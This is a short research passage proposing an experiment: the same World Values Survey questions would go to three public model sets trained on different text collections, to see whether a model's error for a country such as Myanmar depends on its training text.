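A first test could use the three public sets of models from Held and colleagues, each trained on a different text collection. Ziems and colleagues used only the 85 models trained on filtered web pages. Giving all three sets the same WVS questions would show whether the error for a country depends on the training text when compute is equal. If Myanmar's error varied between the collections as the humanities gap did, the text would be the likely cause. If it did not vary, the result would be harder to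 interpret, because all three collections may contain very little about Myanmar. Researchers would then need to train two otherwise identical models, one with much more writing by people in Myanmar.
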